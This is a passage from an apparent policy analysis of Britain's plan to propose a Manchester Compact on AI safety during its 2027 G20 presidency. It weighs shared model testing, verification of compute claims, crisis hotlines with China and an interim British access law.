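The government wants to deal with that problem through an international agreement. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to propose a Manchester Compact on AI safety. Burnham wants agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification, according to Business Quarter. He has kept open the option of introducing protections in Britain before the negotiations end.

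The G20 is a sensible place to seek common tests, because both the United States and China belong to it. If both accepted them, a developer could not avoid testing by choosing a different market, and Britain would not risk its access by asking for it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have already called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

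But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding. A compact that both the US and China could sign might well just repeat the Seoul commitments in slightly firmer language. To do more, it would have to specify who tests a model, what the testers may see and what happens when a government refuses them access. American officials were reluctant to let even a close ally test models first, so they would probably object to sharing unreleased ones with Chinese inspectors.

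Governments might agree on verification more easily than on shared testing. Each could test its own companies' models and prove certain facts to the others, such as how much computing power a training run used. Narayan says the government will explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help to verify claims about AI systems. This work is still at an early stage, and proof that a developer ran a test would not show that the test was adequate. Metreweli's proposed crisis hotlines with China would require less and could start sooner, though they would be useful mainly after something has gone wrong.

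The other difficulty is that OpenAI, at the pace it kept this autumn, would release about five more flagship models during a year of negotiations. The committee has asked for evidence on a global convention in 2027, but also wants domestic measures in the short and medium term. The two plans are compatible, because a modest British access law would give ministers a concrete model to offer other countries, and Parliament could replace it if the G20 agreed on something better.
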